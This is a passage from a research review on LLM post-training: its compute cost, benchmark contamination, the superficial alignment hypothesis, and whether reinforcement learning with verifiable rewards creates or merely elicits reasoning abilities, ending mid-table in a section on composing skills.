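The best measurements come from the Olmo models. For OLMo 2 32B, pretraining and mid-training took over 90% of the training budget, as Ai2's *OLMo 2 32B* reports. For Olmo 3, *Olmo 3* describes about 47 days of pretraining and 9 days of post-training on a cluster of 1,024 chips, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, then counted everything, including failed runs and experiments:

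| Part of Olmo 3's development | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
| 32-billion-weight base, including the first instruction tuning | 1,120,912 |
| Further post-training, reasoning version | 96,561 |
| Further post-training, direct-answer version | 7,128 |
| All final runs, both model sizes | 1,485,329 |
| Experiments and failed runs | 6,849,712 |

(The 21-day extension for Olmo 3.1 took about 113,000 chip-hours by itself, so the figure for the reasoning version probably covers only the first release.)

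Counting only its final run, the reasoning version's further post-training cost less than a tenth as much as the base model. But experiments and failed runs made up 82% of all chip-hours, and over 91% in every post-training stage. Reinforcement learning for the whole Olmo 3 family, including experiments, took about 1.4 million chip-hours, more than the final training of the largest base model. At $2 per chip-hour, total development comes to nearly $17 million, six times the cost of those 56 days. Generating synthetic data took another 4.9 million hours on a different type of chip.

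So fine-tuning costs less than 1% as much as pretraining when it repeats a known recipe on an older kind of model, but finding a new recipe costs much more. Morrison and colleagues cite a separate estimate, based on financial disclosures, that final training runs account for only 10% to 23% of research computing at three large AI companies.

Davidson and colleagues also left human labour out of their cost estimates, though it can be substantial. One of the least compute-intensive techniques they covered, training a verifier to judge each step of a maths solution, took about 0.001% of the pretraining compute, but people had to label 800,000 steps. At five seconds per step, that is more than 1,100 hours of work by people who can follow the maths. Developers who use a stronger model's answers instead avoid this labour, but they depend on that model's training, which doesn't appear in their own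 budget.

Reinforcement learning for agents also needs training environments where a model can act and a program can check the result, such as a software project with automatic tests. Epoch AI says that how fast developers can build these environments is one limit on scaling reasoning training. For GPT-5, it points to a shortage of post-training data and of time and compute for experiments. It gives no price for the environments, and the cost of environments and expert labour at the largest developers remains the least certain part of the comparison with pretraining.

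### How measured gains become inflated

Post-training can look far more effective than it is if the training data is contaminated, meaning that it contains test questions or close copies of them. Zhang and colleagues found an extreme case in "Benchmaxx", a model with about 1 billion weights that scored 83% on BBH and 48% on MATH Level 5. The next-best models from the same base scored 36% and 8%. Zhang and colleagues did not investigate the cause, but a real advance would probably have shown up in other models too.

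For leading models the evidence is less clear. Zhang and colleagues tested whether models released after the AIME 2025 exam did better on it than their scores on an older maths test would predict. Across 90 models there was a small positive difference, which could easily be due to chance ($p = 0.15$). This test can only detect contamination specific to AIME. It would miss heavy training on competition maths in general, which raises scores without leaked questions. The LessWrong post *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* lists such benchmark-focused training as one reason estimates of compute savings come out too high.

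A poor prompt lowers the starting score, which makes the gain from training look larger than it is. In Davidson and colleagues' analysis of the InstructGPT data, giving GPT-3 a good prompt improved its ratings by more than a 130-fold increase in model size did. Anyone who compared the finished model with unprompted GPT-3 would have credited training with the improvement available from the prompt alone. *Olmo 3* mentions research in which fixing the prompt template helped more than the reinforcement learning under study.

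Results from different test set-ups can hardly be combined. Pretraining the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 base took about $10^{24}$ operations, assuming six operations per weight per token. It scored 77.6% on BBH before any post-training, well above the 70.0% that Zhang and colleagues give as the limit for post-trained models at that level of compute. The most likely explanation is that the two groups ran the benchmark differently.

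Weak baselines have a similar effect. The gain of 22 for coding puzzles came from a comparison with models that had no coding fine-tuning. A related experiment had a fairer baseline, a small model fine-tuned on a larger one's unchecked solutions. This fine-tuning raised the small model's score from 7.5% to 21.5%, and using an interpreter to filter out wrong solutions raised it to 38.2%. Checking therefore accounts for only 16.7 of the 30.7 points gained over no fine-tuning.

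Scores can also understate the gains from training. *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* (2026) notes that if the base model already scores 96%, training can add at most four points, however much the model improves. The paper measures pass@32, which leaves especially little room on easy tests. Its evidence did not settle whether training had improved the models' coding at all. It also found that an earlier test, which looked at which problems had changed from unsolved to solved, could not distinguish a training effect from sampling noise.

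## How little information is needed to bring out an ability?

If a base model already has most of the abilities it shows after post-training, a little training should be enough to bring them out. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) turned this idea into a testable claim, the superficial alignment hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a model learns nearly all of its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and alignment only teaches it which formats to use with people.

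### A thousand examples

To test the hypothesis, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a Meta base model with 65 billion weights on 1,000 pairs of prompts and responses, about 750,000 tokens in all, without preference learning. They took 750 pairs from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit and 50 from an existing collection of tasks, and wrote the other 200 themselves. The prompts covered many subjects, but the responses all had the style of a helpful assistant.

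Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers to 300 prompts with other models' answers. They rated LIMA's answer as equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. LIMA also tended to beat the same base model fine-tuned on Alpaca's 52,000 examples. Zhou and colleagues read 50 of LIMA's answers and found that 44 met the prompt's requirements.

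More examples of the same kind didn't help. In tests on a smaller model, a 16-fold increase in Stack Exchange examples left the ratings flat, while filtering the examples for quality raised them by half a point on a six-point scale. But a few examples of a missing format made a large difference. LIMA's training set had no multi-turn conversations, and the model failed to follow the prompt within three exchanges in 6 of 10 test conversations. After the team added 30 dialogues and trained again, the share of excellent replies rose from 45% to 76%. Thirty dialogues can hardly teach a model to hold a conversation from scratch, so most of that ability must have come from pretraining.

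LIMA's ratings, like those of the models that imitated ChatGPT, are weaker evidence about knowledge and reasoning, because most of LIMA's test prompts asked for advice or writing where style matters a lot.

### A prompt instead of training

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, used base models without further training. Their method, URIAL, puts a fixed text of 1,011 tokens in front of every request. The text describes how a good assistant behaves and gives three sample questions with carefully styled answers.

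GPT-4 and ChatGPT scored answers to 1,000 requests on a scale of 1 to 5 for qualities such as helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety. With URIAL, the base version of Mistral-7B averaged 4.63, against 4.44 for its developer's instruction-tuned version. The base version of Llama-2-70b averaged 4.74, against 4.67 for Meta's RLHF-trained version. The base version of the weaker Llama-2-7b averaged 4.33 with URIAL but only 2.90 with a plain prompt without examples, while Meta's tuned version averaged 4.47. Adding a page of text to the prompt was therefore enough to produce most of the improvement in these scores.

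Lin and colleagues also measured how much tuning changes the model's predictions at each token. They had the tuned Llama-2-7b answer the requests, then checked where each token of its answers ranked in the base model's predictions, given the same request and the answer so far. The token ranked first 77.7% of the time and in the top three 92.2% of the time. The tokens with the largest shifts mostly concerned style or caution, such as "Thank", "However" and "cannot".

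These percentages understate the change. In a 200-token answer, the base model would have chosen a different token about 45 times, and each different choice could have led to a different continuation. The comparison doesn't measure this effect because the base model always continues from the tuned model's text rather than its own. In a long calculation, one wrong digit can spoil the result. Lin and colleagues found that open models, including those with URIAL, were still weak at coding and maths, and they expected that such tasks might need training.

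### A thousand worked solutions

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried a small dataset on these harder tasks in *s1*. They selected 1,000 questions for difficulty, variety and quality, paired each with a written-out solution, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on them. The resulting model beat o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, by up to 27% on competition maths. It had some help at the time of use, because the program could append the word "Wait" when the model tried to finish its reasoning. This made the model continue and raised its AIME 2024 score from 50% to 57%.

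*LIMO* (2025) used only 817 examples and reports 57.1% on AIME and 94.8% on MATH. It proposes that a model needs two things: enough knowledge of the subject from pretraining, and example solutions that show clearly how to use it. The paper suggests that such small datasets could activate reasoning of any complexity, which goes far beyond what a few benchmarks can establish.

The number of examples understates how much help these models had. According to *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025), the solutions for s1 came from a Google reasoning model. The next version, s1.1, used solutions by DeepSeek-R1 instead, according to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026). The model fine-tuned on these solutions had already been through post-training, so the 1,000 examples were in addition to an unknown number of earlier ones.

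A thousand solutions can't contain all the mathematics that s1 needs for new competition problems, so most of it must have come from its earlier training. The solutions could supply a way of working, such as writing out steps and checking them. This fits the finding by Yang and colleagues that the same teacher's solutions led to very different scores in different base models. But the 2025 results don't show whether the base model would have developed that way of working without a stronger teacher. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) concludes that reasoning may be less superficial than the earlier results on chat style suggested.

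### Scores that keep rising

If alignment only teaches a format, performance should stop improving once the model has learned the format. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, found that it doesn't. They fine-tuned base models from the Llama and Mistral families on growing numbers of examples for maths, coding, following instructions, and questions that require combining two facts. The score $P$ rose roughly as a power of the number of examples $D$:

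$$P \propto D^{1/b}$$

Under this formula, each doubling of the data multiplies the score by the same factor, $2^{1/b}$. With $b = 5$, for example, that is an increase of about 15%. (The pattern has to break down eventually, since no score can exceed 100%.)

Raghavendra and colleagues then had GPT-4o sort the models' mistakes by type. Formatting errors mostly stopped falling after 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, but reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling as the training set grew to its full size of several thousand examples.

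They also trained Llama-3-8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and compared it with a copy trained on 1,000 examples from GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. On new GSM8K problems, the LIMA version got 14.7% right and the GSM8K version got 46.5%. But when GPT-4o judged the same answers using LIMA's instructions for raters, it preferred the LIMA version 84.4% of the time and the GSM8K version 0.24% of the time. This seriously weakens the original evidence, because a judge who follows those instructions can prefer a pleasant wrong answer to a terse correct one. High ratings after 1,000 examples therefore don't show that the model can do the tasks.

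Raghavendra and colleagues refute the claim that a small set of examples is always enough to get the best performance. Their objection is weaker against the idea that abilities come from pretraining, because scores would also keep rising if fine-tuning gradually made rare successes common. Only repeated sampling of the base model could rule that out.

In their last experiment, which concerns knowledge, they collected 100 news events from after the model's pretraining data ended. They asked questions that required combining an event with another fact, such as naming the father of a year's most-streamed singer. With the relevant event in the prompt, the base model answered 34% correctly. A copy first trained on such two-step questions, using only older facts, answered 71% correctly. This training added nothing about the events, so it must have improved how the model used information. Training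 on the events themselves also worked to some extent, so fine-tuning can add facts that pretraining never supplied.

### The shortest program that reaches a score

Part of this dispute comes from vague terms. "Knowledge", "capabilities" and "format" have no exact definitions in the hypothesis, and neither does a "small" number of examples. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace them with a single number, the length of the shortest computer program that reaches a given score. For a task $T$, a target score $\delta$ and a model with weights $\theta$, they define the task complexity as

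$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

where $P_\theta$ is a program that can use the model for free. Without a model, a program that solves 90% of school maths problems would presumably be very long, because it would have to handle both language and arithmetic. The hypothesis then becomes the claim that many such tasks need only a short program once a pretrained model is available.

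Vergara-Browne and colleagues looked for short programs of three kinds. Some put a few examples in the prompt, some fine-tune the model on a few examples before using it, and some contain the weights of a small adapter such as LoRA. The first two kinds save space by using the model's own predictions to compress their examples. A token to which the model gives probability $p$ takes up $-\log_2 p$ bits, so predictable text takes up little space. A token with a probability of one half takes 1 bit, and one with a probability of one in a thousand takes about 10.

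On GSM8K, the pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. A program of 4,358 bits, or 545 bytes, brought Olmo 3 32B to 72.2%. Most of that program is ordinary code, since the scripts for the shortest methods take up roughly 2,800 to 3,700 bits, which leaves less than 200 bytes for the examples. In translation from English to French, a 3,992-bit program raised Olmo 3 7B from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation. Nobody could fit arithmetic or French into so little space, so these results are strong evidence that both were already in the models.

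Higher scores require far more information. A program of about 1.2 million bits, the size of a typical image file, took Olmo 3 32B to 78.4% on GSM8K, so the last six points required about 275 times as much information as everything before. Vergara-Browne and colleagues answer Raghavendra and colleagues by pointing out that the definition includes the target score, so a task can require little information up to one score and much more beyond it. A curve that keeps rising with more data therefore does not contradict the hypothesis. The answer is reasonable, but it makes the hypothesis weaker than the original. Zhou and colleagues spoke of capabilities in general, while the new version allows the best performance on a task to require a great deal of information. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also decline to set a limit below which a program counts as short.

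They then compared models before and after post-training. The table gives the best score any of their programs reached with the pretrained model, and the program length needed to reach it.

| Model and test | Best score with the pretrained model (%) | Program length needed (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B, GSM8K | 67.6 | 5 million |
| Olmo 3 7B, IFEval (exact instructions) | 68.5 | 25 million |
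| SmolLM3 3B, GSM8K | 58.4 | 50 billion |

The figure for SmolLM3 is about the size of all its weights, so the best program was practically a retrained copy of the model. The post-trained versions scored higher, and lengthening the program beyond about 10,000 bits made little difference to their scores. Post-training therefore cut the necessary program length by a factor of 500 in the first case and by a factor of millions in the last. This suggests that post-training makes it easy to reach a high score that pretraining already made possible.

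However, post-training used a lot of data to achieve this, about 45 billion tokens in Olmo 3's case. The program can be short because the weights now hold what the model learned from those tokens. Both models' post-training data also included training material for GSM8K and IFEval, which could explain part of the drop, as Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge. Mid-training may explain another part, since the pretrained checkpoints date from before that stage.

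All of these lengths are upper limits, because no procedure can find the shortest program for every task. A 545-byte program proves that 545 bytes are enough, but a program may run to several gigabytes only because nobody has found a shorter one. The lengths also don't measure the work of finding the programs. The researchers could draw on 395,000 maths examples and try many settings, and a developer without those resources might not find the 545-byte program.

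### Telling elicitation from teaching

Li and Liu noted that a higher score alone doesn't show whether training brought out an ability or taught it. In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) try to separate the two cases by measuring how much information the model absorbs during training.

They explain the measure with two people, Alice and Bob, who have identical copies of a model. Both have the training questions, but only Alice has the answers. For each question, she sends Bob the correct answer, compressed with the model's current predictions, and both then train their copies on it. Answers that the model already expects cost few bits, and surprising ones cost many. At the end, Bob has exactly the same trained model as Alice. The total length of her messages is the sum of the losses, each measured just before the model trains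 on that answer. Some of this cost would remain even with the finished model, because no model predicts every answer perfectly. Subtracting that part gives the excess description length:

$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i) - n\, L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$$

Here $\ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i)$ is the loss on the $i$-th answer before training on it, and $L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$ is the finished model's average loss on new questions.

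Suppose two models each train on 1,000 examples, and both go from a loss of 3 bits per answer to 0.2. The first model's loss falls steadily over the first 10 examples and then stays level. Over those 10 examples it averages 1.4 bits above its final level, so the EDL is 14 bits. The second model's loss falls steadily over all 1,000 examples, so its EDL is 1,400 bits. The first model needed very little information to reach the same final loss, while the second absorbed a hundred times as much.

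Memorisation alone does not increase the EDL. If the labels are coin flips, each takes 1 bit to encode during training, and labels for new questions still take 1 bit each, so the EDL is zero even if the model has memorised the whole training set.

A low EDL does not by itself prove that an ability was already latent. Donoway and colleagues show that a single example can remove many bits of uncertainty about the rule behind a task, so a model can sometimes learn a simple new rule from very little data. The loss also falls early in training as the model learns the answer format, which is separate from the ability itself. EDL depends on the training method and the order of the examples too. The paper supports the measure with proofs and toy models, but researchers would still have to apply it to large models to find out how clearly it separates latent abilities from new ones. The distinction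 matters for safety because people with few resources could bring out a dangerous ability that is already latent, whereas they would need much more data to teach it from scratch.

### Elicitation without labels

If the model already has the ability, it may not need correct answers from outside at all. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) introduced a method, internal coherence maximization, that starts from questions alone. In the version for large datasets, the program works as follows:

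1. The pretrained model labels every question itself, for instance by marking proposed answers as right or wrong.
2. Where labels contradict each other, the program replaces them with the most probable consistent set.
3. It splits the data into several parts, trains a copy of the model on all parts but one, and has that copy relabel the part left out.
4. It resolves any new contradictions, merges the parts, trains the model on the updated labels, and repeats the process.

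The method favours labels that the model can predict from its other labels. A random mistake tends to disappear because nothing in the rest of the data supports it.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) reports that this method and several related ones have matched supervised fine-tuning on correct labels. On those tasks, the labels contributed nothing that the model couldn't supply itself, which is very strong evidence for elicitation. The paper attributes this success to pretraining. A set of answers is coherent if the pretrained model gives them a high probability of occurring together, and because that model has learned from an enormous amount of text, coherent answers are often true. The paper therefore calls the whole process semi-supervised. But if a misconception is widespread in the pretraining text, the model's mistakes will also be coherent, and the method has no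 outside information to correct them.

### Exchanging states between models

All of this evidence comes from models' outputs. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, looked inside six base models with 4 to 12 billion weights and their post-trained versions. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer computes an internal state for every token. A probe, a simple classifier trained on these states, can show whether the states contain particular information, even when the model's answers don't reflect it.

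In one test, Laubrock gave six base models true and false statements containing a negation, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Probes separated the true statements from the false ones perfectly in all six models. Two of the models, Qwen3 and OLMo 3, also answered perfectly. The other four did not, but post-training largely or completely corrected their answers.

To find out where the repair happens, Laubrock ran both versions of a model on the same prompt and, at a chosen layer, replaced one version's states with the other's, but only at chosen tokens. If post-training changes only how the model answers, not its understanding of a statement, then swapping states at the statement's tokens should have no effect. Swapping them at the tokens after the statement, where the model prepares its answer, should carry over the whole repair.

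The results largely matched this prediction from about the middle of the network onward. At layer 16 of 32, transferring the fine-tuned version's states at the tokens after the statement raised the OLMo 2 base model's score from 0.63 to 3.26, slightly above the fine-tuned version's score. In the earlier layers, the states at the tokens of the statement itself also mattered. The last column of the table gives the largest share of the repair that these states alone transferred to the base model.

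| Model | Base model's answers | Post-trained model's answers | Repair carried by the statement's own states |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.80 | 3.10 | 82% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.97 | 4.54 | 45% |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.88 | 4.54 | 23% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 3.46 | 19% |

In OLMo 2, fine-tuning had therefore changed how the model represents a negated statement, even when the question came after the statement and the model could not yet have used it. Laubrock describes the results as partial support for the hypothesis. The information was there before post-training, but the change went deeper than format. (The two Gemma base models rarely answered with "True" or "False" at all, so their figures are less certain.)

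By contrast, on statements without negation about a wide range of facts, the probes were far from perfect, and the base models already did almost as well. OLMo 2 scored 1.79 before post-training and 1.84 after it, compared with 2.15 for a probe. Post-training helped models use information they already had, but did almost nothing where the information was missing.

Fine-tuning can also make a model use its information less well, as it did on average when Laubrock asked models whether a person or an AI had written a text. Here too, a small number of examples had a large effect. Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations and about 2,000 news texts correctly labeled by authorship. The resulting model separated new articles of the same kind almost perfectly, scoring 4.28, while a version trained on the same texts with random labels scored 0.13. Probes could detect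 authorship from the base model's states about as well as from those of the fine-tuned versions, so the labels had mainly taught the model which of its existing information to use.

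## Does reinforcement learning create abilities or make existing ones reliable?

Reinforcement learning is the hardest case for the view that post-training only brings out abilities a model already has. RLVR raised the score of DeepSeek's base model on AIME 2024 from 15.6% to 77.9%, and it changed much more than the format of the answers. In theory, training with a KL penalty only changes how often a model gives answers it could already give. But real training doesn't fully match the theory, and some recipes use no KL penalty.

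The simplest test is to give the base model many more attempts and see whether it eventually solves the same problems as the trained model.

### Giving the base model more attempts

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran this test on maths, programming and visual reasoning. They compared models before and after RLVR, drawing up to 1,024 samples per problem. Most were Qwen models with 7 to 32 billion weights. The trained models did better at pass@1, but their lead shrank as $k$ grew, and the base models usually overtook them at large $k$. On Minerva, a set of maths and science problems, a 32-billion-weight base model led its trained version by about 9 points at $k = 128$.

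The trained models solved almost no problems that their starting models could not. Of the 30 problems on AIME 2024, a base model with 7 billion weights solved 23 at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all among those 23. On one group of programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, only one of which the starting model had not solved.

Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 olympiad-level maths problems. The table shows its scores as training went on.

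| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

After step 150, pass@1 on new problems rose by only 3 points, while pass@256 fell by more than 4. On the easier MATH-500, pass@256 barely changed. Less varied output explains part of the loss, but the trained model still trailed the base model at large $k$ when the team raised its sampling randomness to match the base model's.

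*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) offers an explanation for the lost solutions. In its simplified model, a problem has a common wrong approach and a rare correct one, and training can make the wrong approach dominant before a correct attempt appears. The losses should then occur mainly on problems that the base model solves only occasionally.

A Qwen model distilled by training on DeepSeek-R1's solutions scored well above its base model at every $k$ that Yue and colleagues tested. They concluded that distillation, unlike RLVR as developers then practised it, can give a model new ways of reasoning.

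*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school maths problems that a small Qwen model got wrong when it always chose the most likely token, but got right after RLVR. Before RLVR, the model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. It succeeded in 23.5% of single attempts on average, so most of these solutions were not rare. The paper found that short training mainly improved formatting, while longer training also brought a modest gain in reasoning.

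### Lucky guesses

Large-$k$ scores also include lucky guesses. In *Beyond Pass@k*, Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) used a set of probability problems with only 30 different answers. The base model solved every problem at least once in 8,192 attempts. Guessing at random among the 30 answers would produce the correct one at least once in 256 attempts more than 99.9% of the time.

They propose a measure that requires some reliability. For $T$ problems, where the model solves problem $i$ with probability $p_i$ per attempt, Cover@$\tau$ is the share of problems with a success rate of at least $\tau$:

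$$\text{Cover@}\tau = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}\{p_i \ge \tau\}$$

Pass@k is a weighted average of this quantity over all values of $\tau$:

$$\text{pass@}k = \int_0^1 k(1-\tau)^{k-1}\, \text{Cover@}\tau \; d\tau$$

At $k = 256$, about 92% of the weight falls on values of $\tau$ below 0.01, so pass@256 depends almost entirely on whether a model ever succeeds rather than how often.

On five kinds of maths problem that differed from the training problems, the model solved 14.9% of problems in at least a fifth of its attempts before GRPO and 22.7% after. When it had to succeed in at least four-fifths of its attempts, the figures were 1.1% and 12.0%. The trained model was clearly ahead when some reliability was required. That makes it more useful, but greater reliability alone is still elicitation of existing abilities.

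*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) counts an attempt as a success only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct. A separate 8-billion-weight language model judged the reasoning, and the researchers checked some of its judgments by hand. By this measure, a 32-billion-weight Qwen model trained with RLVR beat its base model at every $k$ up to 1,024.

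They also explain how a reward for the final answer alone can improve reasoning. Let $p_c$ be the share of solutions with correct reasoning, $\alpha$ the chance that such a solution reaches the right answer, and $\beta$ the chance for a solution with faulty reasoning. In a large group, the average GRPO advantage of a correctly reasoned solution is

$$\frac{(1 - p_c)(\alpha - \beta)}{\sigma}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. With $p_c = 0.2$, $\alpha = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.1$, this comes to +1.46, against −0.36 for faulty reasoning. Training therefore favours sound reasoning even though the checker never looks at it. But the argument only works if the model already produces some sound solutions, so it describes a change in frequency too.

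Yue and colleagues anticipated the guessing problem. It is serious on AIME, where 1,024 random guesses among a thousand equally likely answers would include the right one 64% of the time. They removed the AIME problems that looked easy to guess and found the same pattern on the remaining 18. They also read the solutions behind the correct answers to the hardest problems each model had solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The pattern also appeared in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests. Guessing inflates large-$k$ scores but can't account for the whole result.

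A correct answer that appears once in a thousand attempts also has little practical value unless a checker can find it. But Yue and colleagues used pass@k to measure whether a model can solve a problem at all, not how useful the model is.

### Random rewards

If RLVR mainly makes existing behaviour more common, it might work even when the rewards are wrong. Shao, Li and colleagues tested this in *Spurious Rewards* (2025) by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. Its MATH-500 score rose by about 21 points, compared with 29 points with correct rewards. Rewarding wrong answers also raised the score. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so whatever produced the gain must already have been in the model. One possible source is the model's habit of writing code while reasoning, which became more common during training whatever the reward. The same spurious rewards often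 produced no gain in Llama and OLMo models.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) objected that Qwen had probably seen the test problems in pretraining. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word more than half the time. On newly generated arithmetic problems, which no model could have memorised, only correct rewards brought consistent gains. The random-reward result may therefore reflect recall of memorised solutions more than reasoning, and it is poor evidence that correct rewards are unnecessary.

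Contamination affects the pass@k dispute as well. A base model that has memorised a solution is likely to produce it eventually, which raises its large-$k$ score. Dragoi and colleagues used computer-generated problems for this reason.

### Longer and broader training

In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues argued that earlier experiments had stopped too soon and covered too few subjects. They trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for more than 2,000 steps on maths, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. On some tasks, the trained model solved problems that the starting model had failed in every attempt. The gains tended to be largest on tasks where the starting model was weakest. According to Wen and colleagues, the ProRL team found new reasoning patterns but acknowledged some loss at large $k$.

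This is evidence that RLVR can teach a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before, but the starting model had already been trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions. Some of the skills that looked new may have come from those solutions, and RLVR may have only taught the model to use them.

Longer training alone probably doesn't explain why ProRL's results differ from Yue and colleagues', since pass@256 fell steadily over the 450 steps in Yue's experiment. Yue and colleagues trained on a small set of maths problems with eight attempts each, whereas ProRL used many more problems of different kinds. When Yue and colleagues raised the number of attempts from 8 to 32, large-$k$ scores improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. Wen and colleagues mention another RLVR model that kept its lead over its base model up to 1,024 attempts, most clearly on recent programming problems.

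### Borrowing a few tokens

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied where in a solution RLVR makes the difference. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, which raised its pass@1 on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025 from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then kept the base model's weights fixed and changed only how it generated text.

In the main experiment, both models process the text so far, and the program compares their most likely next tokens. If these match, the base model samples a token as usual. If they differ, the program inserts the trained model's token, and the base model continues from there. The models disagreed at about 4% of positions, or roughly 250 tokens in a typical response.

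| Method | Pass@1 (%) | Share of the gain recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0 | – |
| Base model, forced to start with "Alright" | 13.2 | 35% |
| The same, with the base model's own top token at disagreements | 14.7 | 51% |
| Base model with the trained model's token at disagreements | 18.4 | 90.5% |
| Trained model | 19.3 | 100% |

The trained model opens its responses with "Alright", and that word alone brought a third of the gain. The word contains no mathematics, so it must steer the base model towards a way of working that the model already has. Most of the gain came from later tokens, which are harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues examined 38 correct solutions to problems that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts. In these solutions, three-quarters of the borrowed tokens were ordinary changes of wording, and fewer than 3% were opening or pause words such as "Wait".

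Inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule lowered the base model's score to 4.5%. Pausing to check seems to help only at the right moment, and the trained model is better at choosing when to do it.

The team also tested whether it is enough to make the base model produce its likelier responses more often. Power sampling raises the probability of each response to a power, here 4, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Three responses with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 would then have probabilities of 0.87, 0.11 and 0.02. Karan and Du had reported in 2025 that this method came close to GRPO on MATH-500 without any training. Zhang and colleagues found a smaller effect there, 18% to 27% of the gain across three models. On AIME, with the same limit of 8,192 tokens, power sampling did no better than always taking the base model's most likely token.

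Power sampling favours responses to which the model already assigns high probability, whether or not they are right. That helps on easy problems, where the likeliest answer is often correct, but not on problems where nine attempts in ten fail. Its failure on AIME therefore counts against the idea that RLVR merely sharpens the base model's preferences. It doesn't rule out elicitation in general, because a checker can pick out correct solutions to which the model assigns low probability. The sampling procedure itself also worked poorly on long responses, and 22% of them ended without an answer, compared with 12% under ordinary sampling.

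The 4% figure can easily mislead, because a few changed tokens can reflect a large difference in skill. A grandmaster who overruled a club player on one move in 25 could win many games that the club player would have lost, even though the club player lacks the grandmaster's skill. The trained model has to process the whole solution to choose when to intervene and what to write. But the base model wrote the other 96% of the tokens and did most of the work correctly once it was on a better path. The experiment shows that RLVR's effect is concentrated in a small number of choices, but it doesn't show whether the base model could have learned to make them from its own knowledge.

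With 256 attempts, the mixed system also solved more of the AIME problems (67.5%) than the trained model (61.4%) or the base model (61.6%), though its lead over the base model could be due to chance. So the trained model's choices can be useful without the usual loss of variety. Zhang and colleagues state that none of this proves RLVR created solutions that the base model could not reach.

### Combining separate skills

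Experiments with real maths problems can't fully answer this question, because nobody knows exactly what a base model learned in pretraining. Researchers can control this in artificial tasks. Qu describes a 2025 experiment in which Yuan, Chen and colleagues taught models individual functions such as $f$ and $g$ but withheld the combination $f(g(x))$. Reinforcement learning then taught the models to combine the functions, and the skill carried over to new settings. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can create a new ability, though one built entirely from skills the models already had.

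In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning made models better at choosing and applying strategies they already had, but it didn't give them new ones. The researchers fine-tuned some models to reason only forwards from the given values, some only backwards from the goal, and some in both ways. Before reinforcement learning, the models trained in both ways chose between them at random. Afterwards, they used backward reasoning much more successfully on the problems that suited it. Models trained in a single strategy learned to apply it to longer problems, but their accuracy levelled off at about 60% for forward reasoning and 50% for backward reasoning.

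Qu's *Primitives and Paths* (November 2026) tries to predict these outcomes by measuring, before reinforcement learning, whether the model ever produces a complete solution within a realistic number of attempts and whether it can carry out each step when asked for that step alone. If it can do both, training should make existing solutions more common. If it can carry out every step but never produces a complete solution, it has to learn to combine them. If it can't carry out some of the steps, it probably needs other training first.

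Qu tested this on strings of five digits. Operation F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit, keeping only the last digit of the sum. Applying F and then G to 12345 gives 23451 and then 53451. Qu fine-tuned three small models, each on different examples, and then gave them all the same reinforcement learning, which rewarded an answer only if every step was right. The table shows pass@1 (in per cent) before and after reinforcement learning on problems that combine two to four operations.

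| Examples in fine-tuning | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
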